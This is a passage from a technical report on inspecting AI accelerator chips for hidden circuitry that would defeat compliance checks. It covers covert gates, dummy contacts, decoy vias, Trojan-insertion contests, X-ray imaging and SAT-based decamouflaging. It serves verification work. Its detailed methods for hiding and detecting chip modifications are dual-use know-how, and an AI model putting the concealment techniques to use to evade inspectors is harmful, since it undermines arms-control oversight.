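Shakya and colleagues made ordinary and always-on versions of PMOS and NMOS transistors to test whether an SEM could detect the doped channels, which ranged from 90 nm to 20 micrometres in length. They imaged the transistors at beam energies from 0.8 to 15 keV (thousand electronvolts, a measure of how hard the electrons strike the sample), using one detector that responds mainly to the surface and another that responds mainly to the material. They saw no difference between the two versions in any image.

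This fits the physics of passive voltage contrast, in which a region's brightness depends on how much conductive silicon it can draw charge from. In a PMOS transistor, the doped channel takes its volume from the well around it, so the total volume of conductive silicon stays the same. In an NMOS transistor, the channel increases the total by less than 10 per cent, which is similar to the normal variation between transistors. Shakya and colleagues accept that the method should expose larger changes, such as those in Becker and colleagues' Trojan.

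The comparison was by eye, so it doesn't rule out a small statistical difference. It also covered only SEM images and a brief trial with a focused ion beam, which damaged the surface and gave very poor images of features below 300 nm. Other methods look more promising. An always-on transistor is in effect a depletion transistor, the kind that Skorobogatov's etch exposed in the Z80. The altered layer in the Florida test was about 5 nm deep, close to the thickness of the channels in which Pondini and colleagues mapped active dopants. Nanoprobing is a more direct test, because an always-on transistor passes current when its gate voltage is zero.

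Covert gates might also need a different design in current AI chips. The gate of a FinFET or nanosheet transistor controls a very thin channel from several sides, so it might still switch the channel off despite the extra dopant. A state might have to change the gate metal instead, and the inspector would have to look for a different material. This is an inference, since the Florida team tested only flat structures.

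### Gold contacts with a 17 nm gap

Shakya and colleagues tested dummy contacts less realistically than they tested doped channels. They stacked 100 nm of gold, 10 nm of silicon dioxide and another 100 nm of gold, and the stack looked the same as solid gold 200 nm thick. But contacts on a real chip connect to silicon, wires or both, and these connections affect how quickly the beam's charge drains away. A dummy contact might therefore stand out on a chip even if it looked normal in isolation.

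In 2021, Farheen and colleagues, from the same group, repeated the test with more realistic connections. They made two kinds of real contact and a dummy version of each. A fifth structure was a real contact that could draw charge from much less conductive material. The contacts had the same diameter and height, and the dummies were meant to differ only by an insulating layer 17 nm thick. The team again used gold because it was easy to deposit and, unlike copper, did not oxidise. Leftover residue ruined some of the contacts during manufacture.

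The researchers varied the beam energy from 1 to 25 keV and the time the beam spent on each pixel from 3 to 320 microseconds. At those settings, a million-pixel image takes between three seconds and more than five minutes. The longer times made the images slightly cleaner but revealed nothing new.

| Beam energy | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| 1 keV | Only the surface, where the brightest contacts had no relation to the structure below |
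| 5 and 15 keV | Contacts and the metal beneath them, with slightly better quality at 5 keV |
| 25 keV | Poor images, because the surrounding glass quickly became charged |

At 15 keV, the brightness of the real and dummy contacts overlapped so much that the team could not tell them apart by eye. Only the fifth structure stood out. It was a real contact, but it looked darker than the rest because, Farheen and colleagues explain, it had little material to drain its charge into. The dummy contacts did not darken this way because some charge leaked across the 17 nm gap. An inspector who treated every dark contact as a dummy would therefore have flagged a real contact and missed the dummies.

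#### What the software could tell apart

The team also tried to sort the contacts by type automatically. They cleaned up the images, cropped out each contact and averaged the images of each type. The software then scored every contact by how closely it resembled these averages, using two measures. Euclidean distance compares brightness pixel by pixel, while cosine similarity largely ignores overall brightness and compares the pattern of lighter and darker areas.

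The researchers report the results as the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range of scores across 15 combinations of detector, beam energy and time per pixel.

| Contacts | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real, first pair | 0.77–0.93 | 0.34–0.89 |
| Dummy, first pair | 0.78–0.99 | 0.52–1.00 |
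| Real, second pair | 0.67–0.84 | 0.36–0.82 |
| Dummy, second pair | 0.70–0.84 | 0.51–0.80 |

Scores based on each contact's area, outline and average brightness were mostly worse. Another program, which grouped contacts without using known examples, was right 39 to 74 per cent of the time.

Farheen and colleagues conclude that the difference between real and dummy contacts is insignificant and that covert gates still resist SEM imaging. They describe the perfect score as an outlier and attribute the better results for the first pair to its small sample size. Both explanations are reasonable, but they do not account for all the results in the table. The dummy contacts in the first pair scored 0.9 or higher on at least one of the two measures in 12 of the 15 combinations. Cosine similarity also did better than guessing for every kind of contact in every combination, including the larger second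 pair.

The scores may still be too high. The paper leaves unclear whether the average pictures included the same contacts that the software then scored. If they did, each contact would have resembled its own average partly because it had contributed to that average, an effect that is strongest in small samples. A repeat of the experiment should build the averages from one set of contacts and test them on another.

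#### A weak signal and several copies of the chip

Even a modest difference could be useful to an inspector, because a dummy contact built into the masks is in the same place on every chip. Suppose the true score is 0.8 and errors are independent between chips and follow a bell curve. In a block with 100,000 contacts, an inspector trying to catch 90 per cent of the dummies from one image of each contact would also flag about 54,000 real ones. Averaging images from ten chips would cut that to about 650.

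This calculation is optimistic because some of the variation between contacts comes from their surroundings, which are the same on every chip, so averaging would not remove it. The inspector could partly correct for this by comparing each contact with the same contact in other cells of the same type. If the true score is 0.5, averaging would not help, however many copies the inspector has.

Farheen and colleagues avoided methods that learn from large sets of labelled examples, because a rival would not have thousands of known dummy contacts. They expected such methods to perform far better with enough data. An inspector might be able to get that data by commissioning test chips with known real and dummy contacts, ideally made with the same manufacturing process as the chip under inspection.

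### From the prototype to a production chip

The 2021 prototype differs from an AI chip in ways that could make dummy contacts either easier or harder to find. It used gold, whereas the design calls for tungsten. It had no working transistors, and its contacts were in a simple test pattern rather than among the crowded wiring of a real circuit. Charge leaking across the gap helped to hide the dummy contacts, so a thicker film there might let less charge through and make them darker. Smaller contacts would leave fewer pixels to analyse.

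Surface residue is another reason not to treat the result as final. Low beam energies are the most sensitive to voltage contrast, but at 1 keV the brightness of the contacts seemed to depend on residue from cleaning. The machine described in *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* avoids contamination from the air, so it might give a fairer test of low energies, although that work did not involve camouflaged gates.

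Both Florida papers propose trying microscopes that use helium or neon ions, which typically give stronger voltage contrast than an SEM. Later work from the group still relies on the earlier SEM results.

#### Cutting a contact open

An insulating film inside a contact is hard to see from the contact's end, but a cross-section would expose it directly. Shakya and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst could mill into a contact with a focused ion beam to check for such a film. The microscope that Farheen and colleagues used had such a beam built in, but they report only images of intact contacts.

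A transmission electron microscope, which passes electrons through a very thin slice, should show the film even more clearly, because silicon dioxide differs from tungsten in density and composition. Neither Florida team tried it, but an SEM image of a clean cut might be enough for a film 10 to 17 nm thick.

Shakya and colleagues' defence is that nobody could do this to every gate on a large chip. A single compliance circuit is smaller, but a block of 10,000 gates could still contain 100,000 contacts or more. Even though one slice can pass through several contacts in a row, cutting and imaging them all would be a very large job. The inspector would do better to use software to rank the contacts by their SEM images, then cut open the most suspicious ones and a random sample of the others.

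Nanoprobing could check a contact electrically without cutting it. A needle on the metal above a dummy source contact should measure almost no current, whatever the voltage on the transistor's gate. But Farheen and colleagues describe the film as lying between a contact and its metal connection, so polishing away the wiring could also remove the film, and the transistor would then behave normally when probed. An inspector should probably test some suspect gates with the first metal layer still in place.

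A non-conducting contact can also be an accident, as the ruined contacts in the prototype show, so the inspector should check the same position on a second chip.

### Making one circuit look like another

The 2019 design scattered covert gates through a circuit at random, so the recovered netlist would be wrong but would not resemble any particular circuit. In *Designing with Deception*, Fan, Koblah and Forte (2025) use machine learning to place covert gates so that one circuit looks like another. Their simplest example disguises a half adder, which adds two bits, as a full adder, which adds three. They suggest that a circuit for detecting network intrusions could be made to look like a USB or memory controller.

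The method starts with two circuits, one with the desired function and one with the desired appearance. A neural network converts each into a list of 512 numbers, Z_F for the function and Z_A for the appearance. It then blends them:

Z = (1 − p) × Z_F + p × Z_A

With p at 0 the result follows the first circuit, and with p at 1 it follows the second. The network turns the blend back into a circuit, but that circuit usually does not work as intended. A first round of corrections restores the original function, and a second brings the appearance closer to the target, using covert gates wherever function and appearance conflict. All the finished circuits passed a formal check that they still performed the original function.

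This deception is more worrying for an inspector than random placement, because the circuit could look like an approved design. The method also gives inspectors reason to suspect even the simplest cells. Earlier covert gates needed at least two inputs, but Fan and colleagues add a fake inverter and a fake buffer, each with a constant output.

The demonstrations used very small circuits. Those tested against solver programs had between 53 and 166 nodes, and the whole collection used to train and test the network had about 78,000 nodes across 1,853 circuits. The method pads the two circuits to the same size, so a large array of multipliers would still look like a large circuit of some kind, and the state would need an innocent explanation for its size. A compliance circuit is closer in scale to the examples, though probably still much larger. *Scalable IP Mimicry* (December 2025), a follow-up,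 aims to overcome the limits on scale.

Both 2025 papers call covert gates the state of the art in camouflage because, as far as their authors know, nobody has published a successful attack on them. This is weak evidence that the gates are secure, because outside researchers may have had no covert gates to examine. Shakya and colleagues left making complete covert gates to future work, Farheen and colleagues were still looking for an opportunity to put them on a chip, and Fan and colleagues worked only with simulated circuits. Sugawara and colleagues, by contrast, had a working chip on which to test dopant camouflage.

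The disguised circuits may themselves contain clues. One of the new cells looks like a NAND and can receive both a signal and its inverse, but it passes on only one of them. A true NAND with those inputs would always output 1, so design software would normally remove it as redundant. An inspector could search the extracted netlist for gates whose apparent output never changes and cross-section those first. Another sign would be a wire that appears to feed a gate's output back to its own input with no storage element in between, because digital designers normally avoid such loops. Shakya and colleagues kept these loops out of their circuits, so a netlist without them is not evidence that every input works.

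## Telling decoy wiring from ordinary filler

A contact that does not conduct hides a change inside a gate, and a via that does not conduct hides a change between gates, because the image shows a connection that the circuit lacks. But a puzzling piece of metal may have an innocent explanation, since every modern chip contains a lot of filler, which is metal and silicon that carries no signals. Inspectors can usually distinguish decoy wires from filler by their connections, because decoy wires run between working gates and most filler is not connected to any signal.

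### One gate with two netlists

Digital designers normally give each gate input exactly one source. Decoy wiring brings several wires to the same input, each through its own via, but only one via conducts. The 2020 version of *Obfuscating the Interconnects* uses four wires for each input: two carry signals from elsewhere in the circuit, one carries a constant 0 and one carries a constant 1.

For example, a designer can use a NAND gate as an inverter by fixing one of its inputs at 1. Suppose that signals a and w appear to feed the first input, and b and x appear to feed the second.

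| | First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| True netlist | a | Constant 1 | The inverse of a |
| Apparent netlist | a, w, 0 or 1 | b, x, 0 or 1 | Any of ten functions |

An analyst who can't tell which vias conduct has 16 combinations of sources to consider. Seven of them hold the output at 1, one holds it at 0, four invert a single signal, and four give a NAND of two signals, for a total of ten different functions. The same wiring around an XOR gate gives 14 possible functions.

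The circuit in the image could not work as drawn, because if all four vias on an input conducted, they would short both signals to the supply and to ground. Analysts already check extracted netlists for shorted outputs, so they would notice this kind of decoy wiring even if they could not work out the real connections. The declared layout provides a second check that would leave the inspected state with something to explain. Either the file includes the false vias, and software that extracts a netlist from it will report the same shorts, or the file omits them, and the chip has vias that the file lacks.

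A single false via on an ordinary wire would be harder to notice, because the image would match the file and show no short. But it would leave the gate input undriven, so the input's voltage would drift. For the gate to work reliably, something else would have to drive that input, and the inspector could look for it. This is an inference, because the New York scheme always surrounds the real via with visible alternatives.

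### Magnesium vias across a whole chip

The scheme makes its real vias from magnesium, which oxidises when exposed, and its false ones from magnesium oxide, an insulator. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* reports that Chen and colleagues, who proposed these materials, made samples in which the magnesium oxidised completely within a few minutes. The samples partly answer Shakya and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could manufacture such wiring reliably, but they do not show that a factory could make millions of working magnesium vias.

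The New York team produced complete layouts with a 45 nm cell library and put the decoys in the fifth and sixth metal layers, but they did not manufacture a chip. The table gives the average increases for seven test circuits.

| Share of connections camouflaged | Area | Power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| 60% | 13.6% | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| 100% | 27.9% | 31.0% | 23.1% |

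Across a larger set of circuits, full camouflage added 33 per cent to area, 25 per cent to power and 19 per cent to delay. Almost all of the extra area is room for wiring, because most of the gates stay the same. The cell with 19 contacts adds much more area, about 150 per cent when it replaces only half the gates. The overhead of full camouflage is low enough that a state could treat a whole accelerator this way, although the decoys would be visible everywhere.

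The team tested the scheme with a SAT solver, a program that finds values that satisfy logical constraints or proves that none exist. The solver used a working chip's outputs to rule out wrong readings of the wiring. With 10 per cent of the connections camouflaged, it recovered one circuit of about 3,300 cells in an average of 137 seconds. With all of them camouflaged, it recovered none of the test circuits within 48 hours, and some further runs of seven days also failed. Chen and colleagues had camouflaged far fewer wires, and the solver took between seven seconds and about two hours to recover the circuits in their version.

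These times matter less to an inspector, who has a declared source to check for every input.

The constant wires are another clue. Ordinary designs use them sparingly, for special registers or to switch features on and off. The New York team realised that a rival might ignore the constants, so they rebuilt half of the inverters and buffers as gates that need a constant to work. This makes the constants harder to dismiss, but an inspector would still notice constant wires running to a large share of the gates. The production records should also show extra steps, because the factory has to put two materials into the same via layer.

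### A connection that the threshold voltage switches off

Designers can also make a connection dead without false vias. *A Novel Interconnect Camouflaging Technique using Transistor Threshold Voltage* (Jang and Ghosh, 2017) does this with a multiplexer, a circuit that passes on one of several inputs. The factory permanently sets which input is passed on, whereas an ordinary multiplexer uses a control signal to select it.

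Each incoming wire passes through an NMOS transistor, and all the transistors receive the same fixed gate voltage. The transistor on the real wire has a low threshold voltage, so it conducts, while those on the decoy wires have a high threshold and stay off. In the 45 nm simulations, the gate voltage was 0.7 volts and the two thresholds were 0.35 volts below and above normal. If the normal threshold is 0.62 volts, the low threshold is 0.27 volts and the high one is 0.97 volts.

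Camouflaging 5 per cent of the connections with two-input multiplexers added 15 per cent to area, 14 per cent to power and 20 or 25 per cent to delay (the paper gives both figures). At 15 per cent of connections, the increases were 33, 29 and 44 per cent. The magnesium scheme covered more connections with smaller increases, though on different test circuits.

Jang and Ghosh also point out that the disguise fails when a signal goes only to the multiplexer. That connection must be real, because otherwise the signal would have no use, so they leave such signals out of their scheme. An inspector can apply the same reasoning to any group of possible sources by checking where else each one goes.

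The multiplexer is also conspicuous because it has several inputs but no control signal, and a fixed voltage feeds all of its pass transistors. To tell which input is live, the inspector would have to measure the transistors' thresholds, for instance by nanoprobing. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* treats threshold-based camouflage as already broken by Sugawara and colleagues' voltage-contrast experiment, but that experiment distinguished types of dopant, not amounts.

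### Structures that belong on an ordinary chip

Harmless structures solve problems in manufacturing, power supply or repair, so inspectors can use a structure's purpose to predict where it should be and what it should touch. For example, *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues) describes spare cells as working gates that designers place but do not fully wire. If engineers find an error late, they can connect a spare by changing only the metal layers. A spare whose output is already connected to something needs an explanation.

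| Structure | Purpose | Expected position and connections | Suspicious sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal fill | Evens out the amount of metal so that polishing leaves a flat layer | Regular small shapes in gaps between wires, with no link to a signal | A via to a signal wire, or pieces that join into a path between gates |
| Filler cells | Continue the wells and power lines across gaps | Between working cells, with links only to supply and ground | Contacts or wiring that a filler cell does not need |
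| Decoupling cells | Store charge to steady the supply voltage | In gaps, between supply and ground | A link to a signal wire |
| Spare cells | Allow late repairs through wiring alone | Scattered or in small groups, with fixed inputs and unused outputs | A live output with no record of a repair |
| Dummy gates and fins | Continue a regular pattern so that nearby transistors form evenly | At the edges of cells and blocks, at the usual spacing, with no signal | A signal contact, or a path for current between two signals |
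| Redundant blocks | Replace defective memory rows or processor cores | Identical copies beside the working ones, with circuits to swap them in | Copies that differ, or more of them than repairs would explain |
| Blocks switched off by fuses | Disable defective parts or create cheaper versions of a chip | Complete blocks whose control line comes from the fuses | A second circuit that can switch the block back on |

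The same simple test applies to all the structures in the first five rows, because none of them should have a conducting path to a working signal. Software can trace the connections of every structure that the state calls a dummy through all the layers and list the structures that reach a signal. This requires images of the wiring, which the backside pictures of Puschner and colleagues do not provide.

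Decoupling cells deserve particular attention because they store charge. A2, a published Trojan, gradually charges a capacitor from a signal wire and acts when the voltage is high enough. Decoupling capacitors normally sit between supply and ground, so one fed by a signal could be such a trigger.

Metal fill can also cause false alarms. A factory may add it after receiving the design, in which case the designer's GDSII file will not contain it and the comparison will flag huge numbers of harmless shapes. The inspector should ask for the final data used to make the masks.

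Redundant and disabled blocks are harder to confirm as harmless, because they are real circuits with real signal connections. Suppose a chip has 144 identical computing blocks and the state declares that 132 are in use. Switching on the other 12 would raise its computing capacity by 9 per cent. An image can confirm that the blocks exist and show what controls them, but it may not show whether they are off. Some fuses leave a visible break in a wire, but others change a very thin insulating film.

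Fuses also complicate sampling, because factories set them separately on each chip. Finding a block disabled on one chip is therefore weak evidence that it is disabled on the next, even if both came from the same masks. Unless the state can show that disabled blocks are permanently off, an inspector should count them towards the chip's capacity.

### How much room a finished 7 nm layout leaves

In a contest that began in late 2022, Knechtel and colleagues tested whether a crowded layout leaves room for a hidden circuit. Four "blue" teams, totaling 23 designers, tried to harden six layouts against additions. The layouts were encryption circuits of about 9,700 to 264,000 cells, in an academic version of a 7 nm FinFET process. A "red" team of three then tried to insert 36 hardware Trojans.

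Design software places cells in rows divided into small slots called placement sites. In the original layouts, cells filled 53 to 84 per cent of these sites, and wires left 59 to 68 per cent of the routing tracks free. The rules banned spare and filler cells because a Trojan could replace them, so the blue teams had to close the gaps by shrinking the layouts, moving cells and adding working components such as buffers.

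The best-filled layout was almost 95 per cent full, but no team eliminated every open site. In one layout, the winning team removed every gap of 20 or more adjoining sites, a threshold based on the space A2 needs. The red team still inserted a Trojan there without breaking any manufacturing rules. Its software made room by removing unnecessary buffers, shrinking oversized gates and moving other cells.

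After the contest, the red team improved its software and tried again on layouts from the top three blue teams.

| | Contest software | Improved software |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan insertions attempted | 108 | 108 |
| Free of manufacturing and timing violations | 1 | 18 |
| Estimated total after repairs by hand | About 45% | About 84% |

The last row is less certain than the others. The red team repaired some layouts by hand and judged that those with more than 30 manufacturing violations were generally beyond repair. The software took only tens of minutes per attempt. Nobody manufactured the layouts, so the contest did not test whether an inspector could find the Trojans in a real chip.

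In the contest, a dishonest factory had to fit each Trojan into someone else's finished design. Each one added less than 0.5 per cent to the cell count, or fewer than 50 cells in a circuit of 10,000. An inspected state that controls the design can leave as much room as it needs for hidden circuitry, so a densely packed layout is weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

The results are more encouraging if the inspector has a layout from before the Trojan was inserted. Making room for a Trojan can change many surrounding cells, and each change is another chance to find a mismatch. This is an inference, and it fails if the state included the Trojan in the declared layout from the start. In that case, the inspector would have to find the Trojan by reviewing the design.

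### X-ray images of wiring inside the chip

X-rays pass through metal and silicon, so they can show a chip's wiring without delayering. In X-ray tomography, as in a hospital CT scan, a computer combines views from many angles into a three-dimensional image. The sharpest X-ray images of chips come from ptychography, which needs no lens. A beam moves across the sample in overlapping steps, and software reconstructs the structure from the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step.

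The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes how a Swiss team used this method to image part of a commercial 7 nm chip at a resolution of 4 nm. The team found that a slight wobble in the beam had blurred earlier images, and corrected for it by taking many short exposures and grouping those with the beam in the same position. But the sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the team had to cut it out of the chip with an ion beam. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), which reported that an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory cut this to one hour.

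The table scales both times up to larger areas. It assumes circular samples 5 micrometres across, no material lost in cutting, four transistors per gate and 100 million transistors per square millimetre.

| Area to image | Samples | At 40 hours each | At one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance circuit of 10,000 gates (400 square micrometres) | About 20 | 34 days | 20 hours |
| Large accelerator die (800 square millimetres) | About 41 million | 186,000 years | 4,600 years |

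Imaging is much faster at lower resolution. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* explains that the number of X-ray photons needed for a given volume rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution. Imaging at 4 nm therefore takes 625 times as many photons as imaging at 20 nm.

A related method, laminography, tilts the axis of rotation so that a wide, flat chip can stay in one piece. The Paul Scherrer Institute used it to image a 16 nm FinFET chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm. The scan took two days to cover a circle 40 micrometres across, and the only preparation was thinning the silicon. A compliance circuit of 10,000 gates could fit inside that circle. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (2025) describes another system for flat samples, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

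A newer microscope at Brookhaven National Laboratory can produce a full three-dimensional image in about an hour instead of a day, according to the US Department of Energy's *One Day’s Work in an Hour* (2026). In early tests on a microelectronic sample, it resolved details smaller than 20 nm in three dimensions.

All of these instruments depend on a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Few countries have one, and a state might refuse to send its chips abroad. A laboratory instrument would be easier to place under joint control. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes one that scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours. The researchers estimate that a scan of less than two hours would have given similar quality. The features on that chip were far larger than those on a current AI chip.

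The Swiss researchers themselves write that high-resolution X-ray imaging is too slow for large-scale chip inspection (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*). They propose to speed it up by exploiting the regular, layered structure of chips. For now, an inspector could X-ray a compliance circuit or a suspicious group of wires, but not a complete accelerator.

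#### Could X-rays tell a real via from a false one?

Ptychographic tomography can also measure a material's electron density, the number of electrons per unit volume, as *Coherent imaging at the diffraction limit* explains. The approximate values below follow from the materials' ordinary solid densities.

| Material | Role in a chip | Electrons per cubic nanometre |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | Real via in the camouflage scheme | 520 |
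| Magnesium oxide | False via in the camouflage scheme | 1,070 |
| Silicon dioxide | Insulator | 660 |
| Copper | Ordinary wires and vias | 2,460 |
| Tungsten | Ordinary contacts | 4,670 |

Magnesium oxide has about twice the electron density of magnesium, so the two should look different if the scan can resolve the via. The connections in the New York layouts were 140 nm wide, much larger than the smallest detail the Swiss laminography scan could resolve. Laminography also leaves the magnesium sealed inside the chip, so it does not oxidise as it would during delayering. Even a scan too noisy to separate the two materials might expose the scheme, because both are much less dense than copper. These are calculations rather than results from real magnesium vias, and thin films can be less dense than solid material.

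A thin insulating film inside a metal via would be harder to see. A scan with 4 nm resolution should resolve a film 10 nm thick, but a scan with 18.9 nm resolution would blur it with the metal. In a tungsten plug, the blurred region would still appear only about 55 per cent as dense as normal. An inspector might notice this in a wide via, but probably not in one about as wide as the scan's resolution.

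X-rays would not show which path is active in Jang and Ghosh's multiplexer. All of its wires and vias are real, and the dopants that set the transistors' threshold voltages change the silicon's electron density by far less than 0.1%.

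## Using a working chip to settle what the images leave open

Dopants and insulating films that don't show in an image still affect a chip's outputs. An inspector with a working copy of the chip can therefore apply chosen inputs and see which interpretation of the images fits the results. Identifying one doubtful gate takes two tests. For circuits with dozens of doubtful gates, software can choose the tests, and in several published examples it needed fewer than a hundred.

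### From one gate to a gate deep in a circuit

The cell with 19 contacts can be a NAND, a NOR or an XOR, and these functions respond differently to the four possible inputs.

| Inputs | NAND | NOR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Input 00 separates XOR from the other two, and 01 separates NAND from NOR. Input 11 would be a wasted test.

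A gate deep inside a chip has no pins of its own. Shakya and colleagues describe two conditions for testing one. The tester must find values for the chip's accessible inputs that put the right bits on the gate, and must carry the gate's output to a point where it can be read. If the output feeds an AND gate, for example, the tester has to hold the AND gate's other input at 1, because a 0 there would make the AND gate output 0 whatever the gate being tested does. Every gate along the path adds a condition of this kind, and the conditions can conflict or depend on another gate whose function is uncertain.

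Storage elements also make testing harder, because the results of one clock cycle feed into the next. Chipmakers therefore build in scan chains, test wiring that links the storage elements into one long row. A tester shifts a chosen bit into each element, runs the chip for one cycle and shifts the results out. The tester can then treat the circuit as many small blocks without memory and check each one directly.

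Rajendran and colleagues argued in 2013 that a designer could choose gates that interfere with one another's tests, which would force a rival to try every combination of gate functions. If each gate has three possible functions, 63 gates have about 10³⁰ combinations.

### Letting a solver choose the tests

El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara refuted this argument in *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (2015). Their method uses a SAT solver to look for informative inputs:

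1. The analyst replaces each doubtful gate in the netlist with a switch that selects one of its possible functions. A few "key" bits control each switch.
2. The analyst makes two copies of this netlist, with the same inputs but separate keys. The solver looks for an input and two keys that make the copies' outputs differ.
3. The analyst applies that input to the working chip and records the output.
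4. From then on, both copies must reproduce the recorded output. This eliminates at least one of the two keys, and often many others.
5. The analyst repeats the search until the solver proves that no input can make two remaining keys disagree.

All the remaining keys then give the same outputs for every input. The true key is one of them, because it always matches the chip's outputs, so any of them gives the chip's function correctly. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022) describes the same procedure for logic locking, a related protection in which a circuit works only with a secret key.

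A small example shows why the method is quick. The first gate takes inputs a and b, and the second takes the first gate's output and input c. Each gate could be a NAND, a NOR or an XOR, which gives nine combinations. For each combination, the table shows the final output for abc = 000 and then for abc = 010.

| | Second gate NAND | Second gate NOR | Second gate XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gate NAND | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
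| First gate NOR | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| First gate XOR | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the chip outputs 0 for the first input, three combinations remain. If it also outputs 0 for the second, the only possibility is a NAND followed by a NOR.

#### Minutes instead of 10¹³ years

El Massad and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmark circuits. They camouflaged the same number of gates as Rajendran and colleagues had, and chose them in the same way. The last column gives the earlier estimates of how long it would take to try every combination at a billion inputs a second.

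| Circuit | Gates | Camouflaged gates | Trying every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| s5378 | 2,779 | 56 | More than 10¹⁰ years |
| c5315 | 2,406 | 63 | More than 10¹³ years |
| c7552 | 3,512 | 65 | More than 10¹⁴ years |
| s9234 | 5,597 | 79 | More than 10²¹ years |
| s38584 | 19,234 | 128 | More than 10⁴¹ years |

The solver method recovered every circuit in less than 2,500 seconds (about 40 minutes), using at most about 70 inputs for each. It also recovered a 160-gate circuit in which every gate was camouflaged. Carefully selecting which gates to camouflage gave no clear advantage over choosing them at random.

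No known algorithm is fast for every circuit, because deciding whether a set of inputs is sufficient is co-NP-complete. But the results suggest that moderate numbers of doubtful gates are manageable. A compliance circuit of 10,000 gates is expected to have about 66 look-alike cells, each with two possible functions. Both numbers are within the range that El Massad and colleagues solved, which suggests but doesn't show that a real compliance circuit would be as easy.

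#### Starting from the declared netlist

An inspector can simplify the search by fixing one copy of the netlist to the declared functions and varying only the other. The solver then searches for inputs on which alternative functions would produce different outputs from the declared ones. The inspector can calculate all of these inputs before receiving a chip, and a single repeatable wrong output would show that the declaration is false.

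However, the method checks behaviour, so the recovered circuit may not match the real one gate by gate, as Keshavarz, Schellenberg and colleagues (2018) stress in *SAT-based Reverse Engineering of Gate-Level Schematics using Fault Injection and Probing*. For example, if the state replaced two buffers in a row with inverters, the changes would cancel out. Such a mismatch would undermine a claim that every cell matches an approved design, but not a claim that a licence check works.

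### Circuits designed to resist the solver

The solver works quickly when each test eliminates many keys, so designers created circuits in which each test eliminates very few. One is a tree of AND gates with, say, 64 inputs, each passing through a cell that could be an inverter or a buffer. The tree outputs 1 for exactly one of 2⁶⁴ input patterns, and the cells determine which one. Almost every test gives 0 and rules out only one key. At a billion tests a second, trying every pattern would take about 585 years. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* mentions an improved attack that eliminates at least two wrong keys per test, but eliminating two per test would only halve the work.

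Shakya and colleagues list several ways researchers have defeated such designs. AppSAT, an approximate attack, periodically estimates how often its current key gives wrong outputs and stops when the error rate is low enough. Removal attacks find and remove the added logic, while bypass attacks leave it in place and correct the few wrong outputs.

An approximate answer is enough for a rival who wants a working copy, but it is less useful to an inspector, because the one input that still gives a wrong output could be a password that disables a licence check.

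But the inspected state would already have had to declare the secret that a tree of this kind protects. If the declared netlist gives the pattern that should produce a 1, the inspector can apply it. Judging from how the tree works, an output of 1 would rule out every other setting of the cells in one test, as long as the inspector can observe that output.

Designers can also camouflage so many gates that the solver stalls. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* concludes that camouflaging 50 to 100 per cent of gates does this, but it relies on failed runs rather than a proof. El Massad and colleagues' method remains the starting point for harder problems. *Function Recovery Attacks in Gate-Hiding Garbled Circuits using SAT Solving* (2026) adapts it to encrypted circuits that hide the type of every gate.

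### Covert gates in solver and production tests

Covert gates look like ordinary cells, so the solver has to treat every gate with more than one input as a possible covert gate. Shakya and colleagues tested this on seven circuits, assuming that any AND, NAND, OR or NOR gate might have dummy inputs. They represented these possibilities in two ways and allowed 12 hours for each attempt. The table gives the faster result.

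| Circuit | Gates | Older camouflage on 5% of gates | Any of four gate types possibly covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1908 | 880 | 0.55 seconds | 3.5 hours |
| C2670 | 1,193 | 0.65 seconds | Not solved |
| C3540 | 1,669 | 0.68 seconds | Not solved |
| C5315 | 2,307 | 3.6 seconds | 4.3 hours |
| C7552 | 3,512 | 4.1 seconds | Not solved |
| arbiter | 11,839 | 64 minutes | Not solved |
| voter | 13,758 | Not solved | Not solved |

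AppSAT did no better within its two-hour limit. Fan and colleagues still relied on this resistance in 2025. But the result depends on how many gates are suspect, and an inspector could reduce that number by ranking contacts by brightness in SEM images.

Shakya and colleagues also used the software that generates production tests. In a circuit with about 85,000 gates, they looked for inputs that would show whether the first input of a NAND or NOR gate was a dummy. They found such inputs for only 92 of the 10,093 gates they examined. However, their condition was strict, because while testing one gate, the software had to neutralise the suspect inputs of all related gates of the same type so that no other covert gate could distort the result.

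An inspector who only wants to find a departure from the declaration can drop that condition. Suppose the declared netlist has a NAND but the chip has a covert NAND with input B disabled. The chip then behaves as if a manufacturing defect had fixed B at 1. Production tests look for such defects, called stuck-at faults. An ordinary production test would therefore probably detect a single covert gate, provided that the inspector generated the test from the declared netlist instead of accepting the state's own. This is an inference, and it is weaker if the state altered several gates whose effects hide one another.

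### AI systems that read netlists and test chips

*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, November 2026) showed that language models can turn a netlist into readable code. The paper's system, LOCA, splits the netlist into blocks that each determine the next values of a related group of storage elements. Separate AI agents rewrite the blocks, and a formal checker rejects any version it cannot prove equivalent to the original gates.

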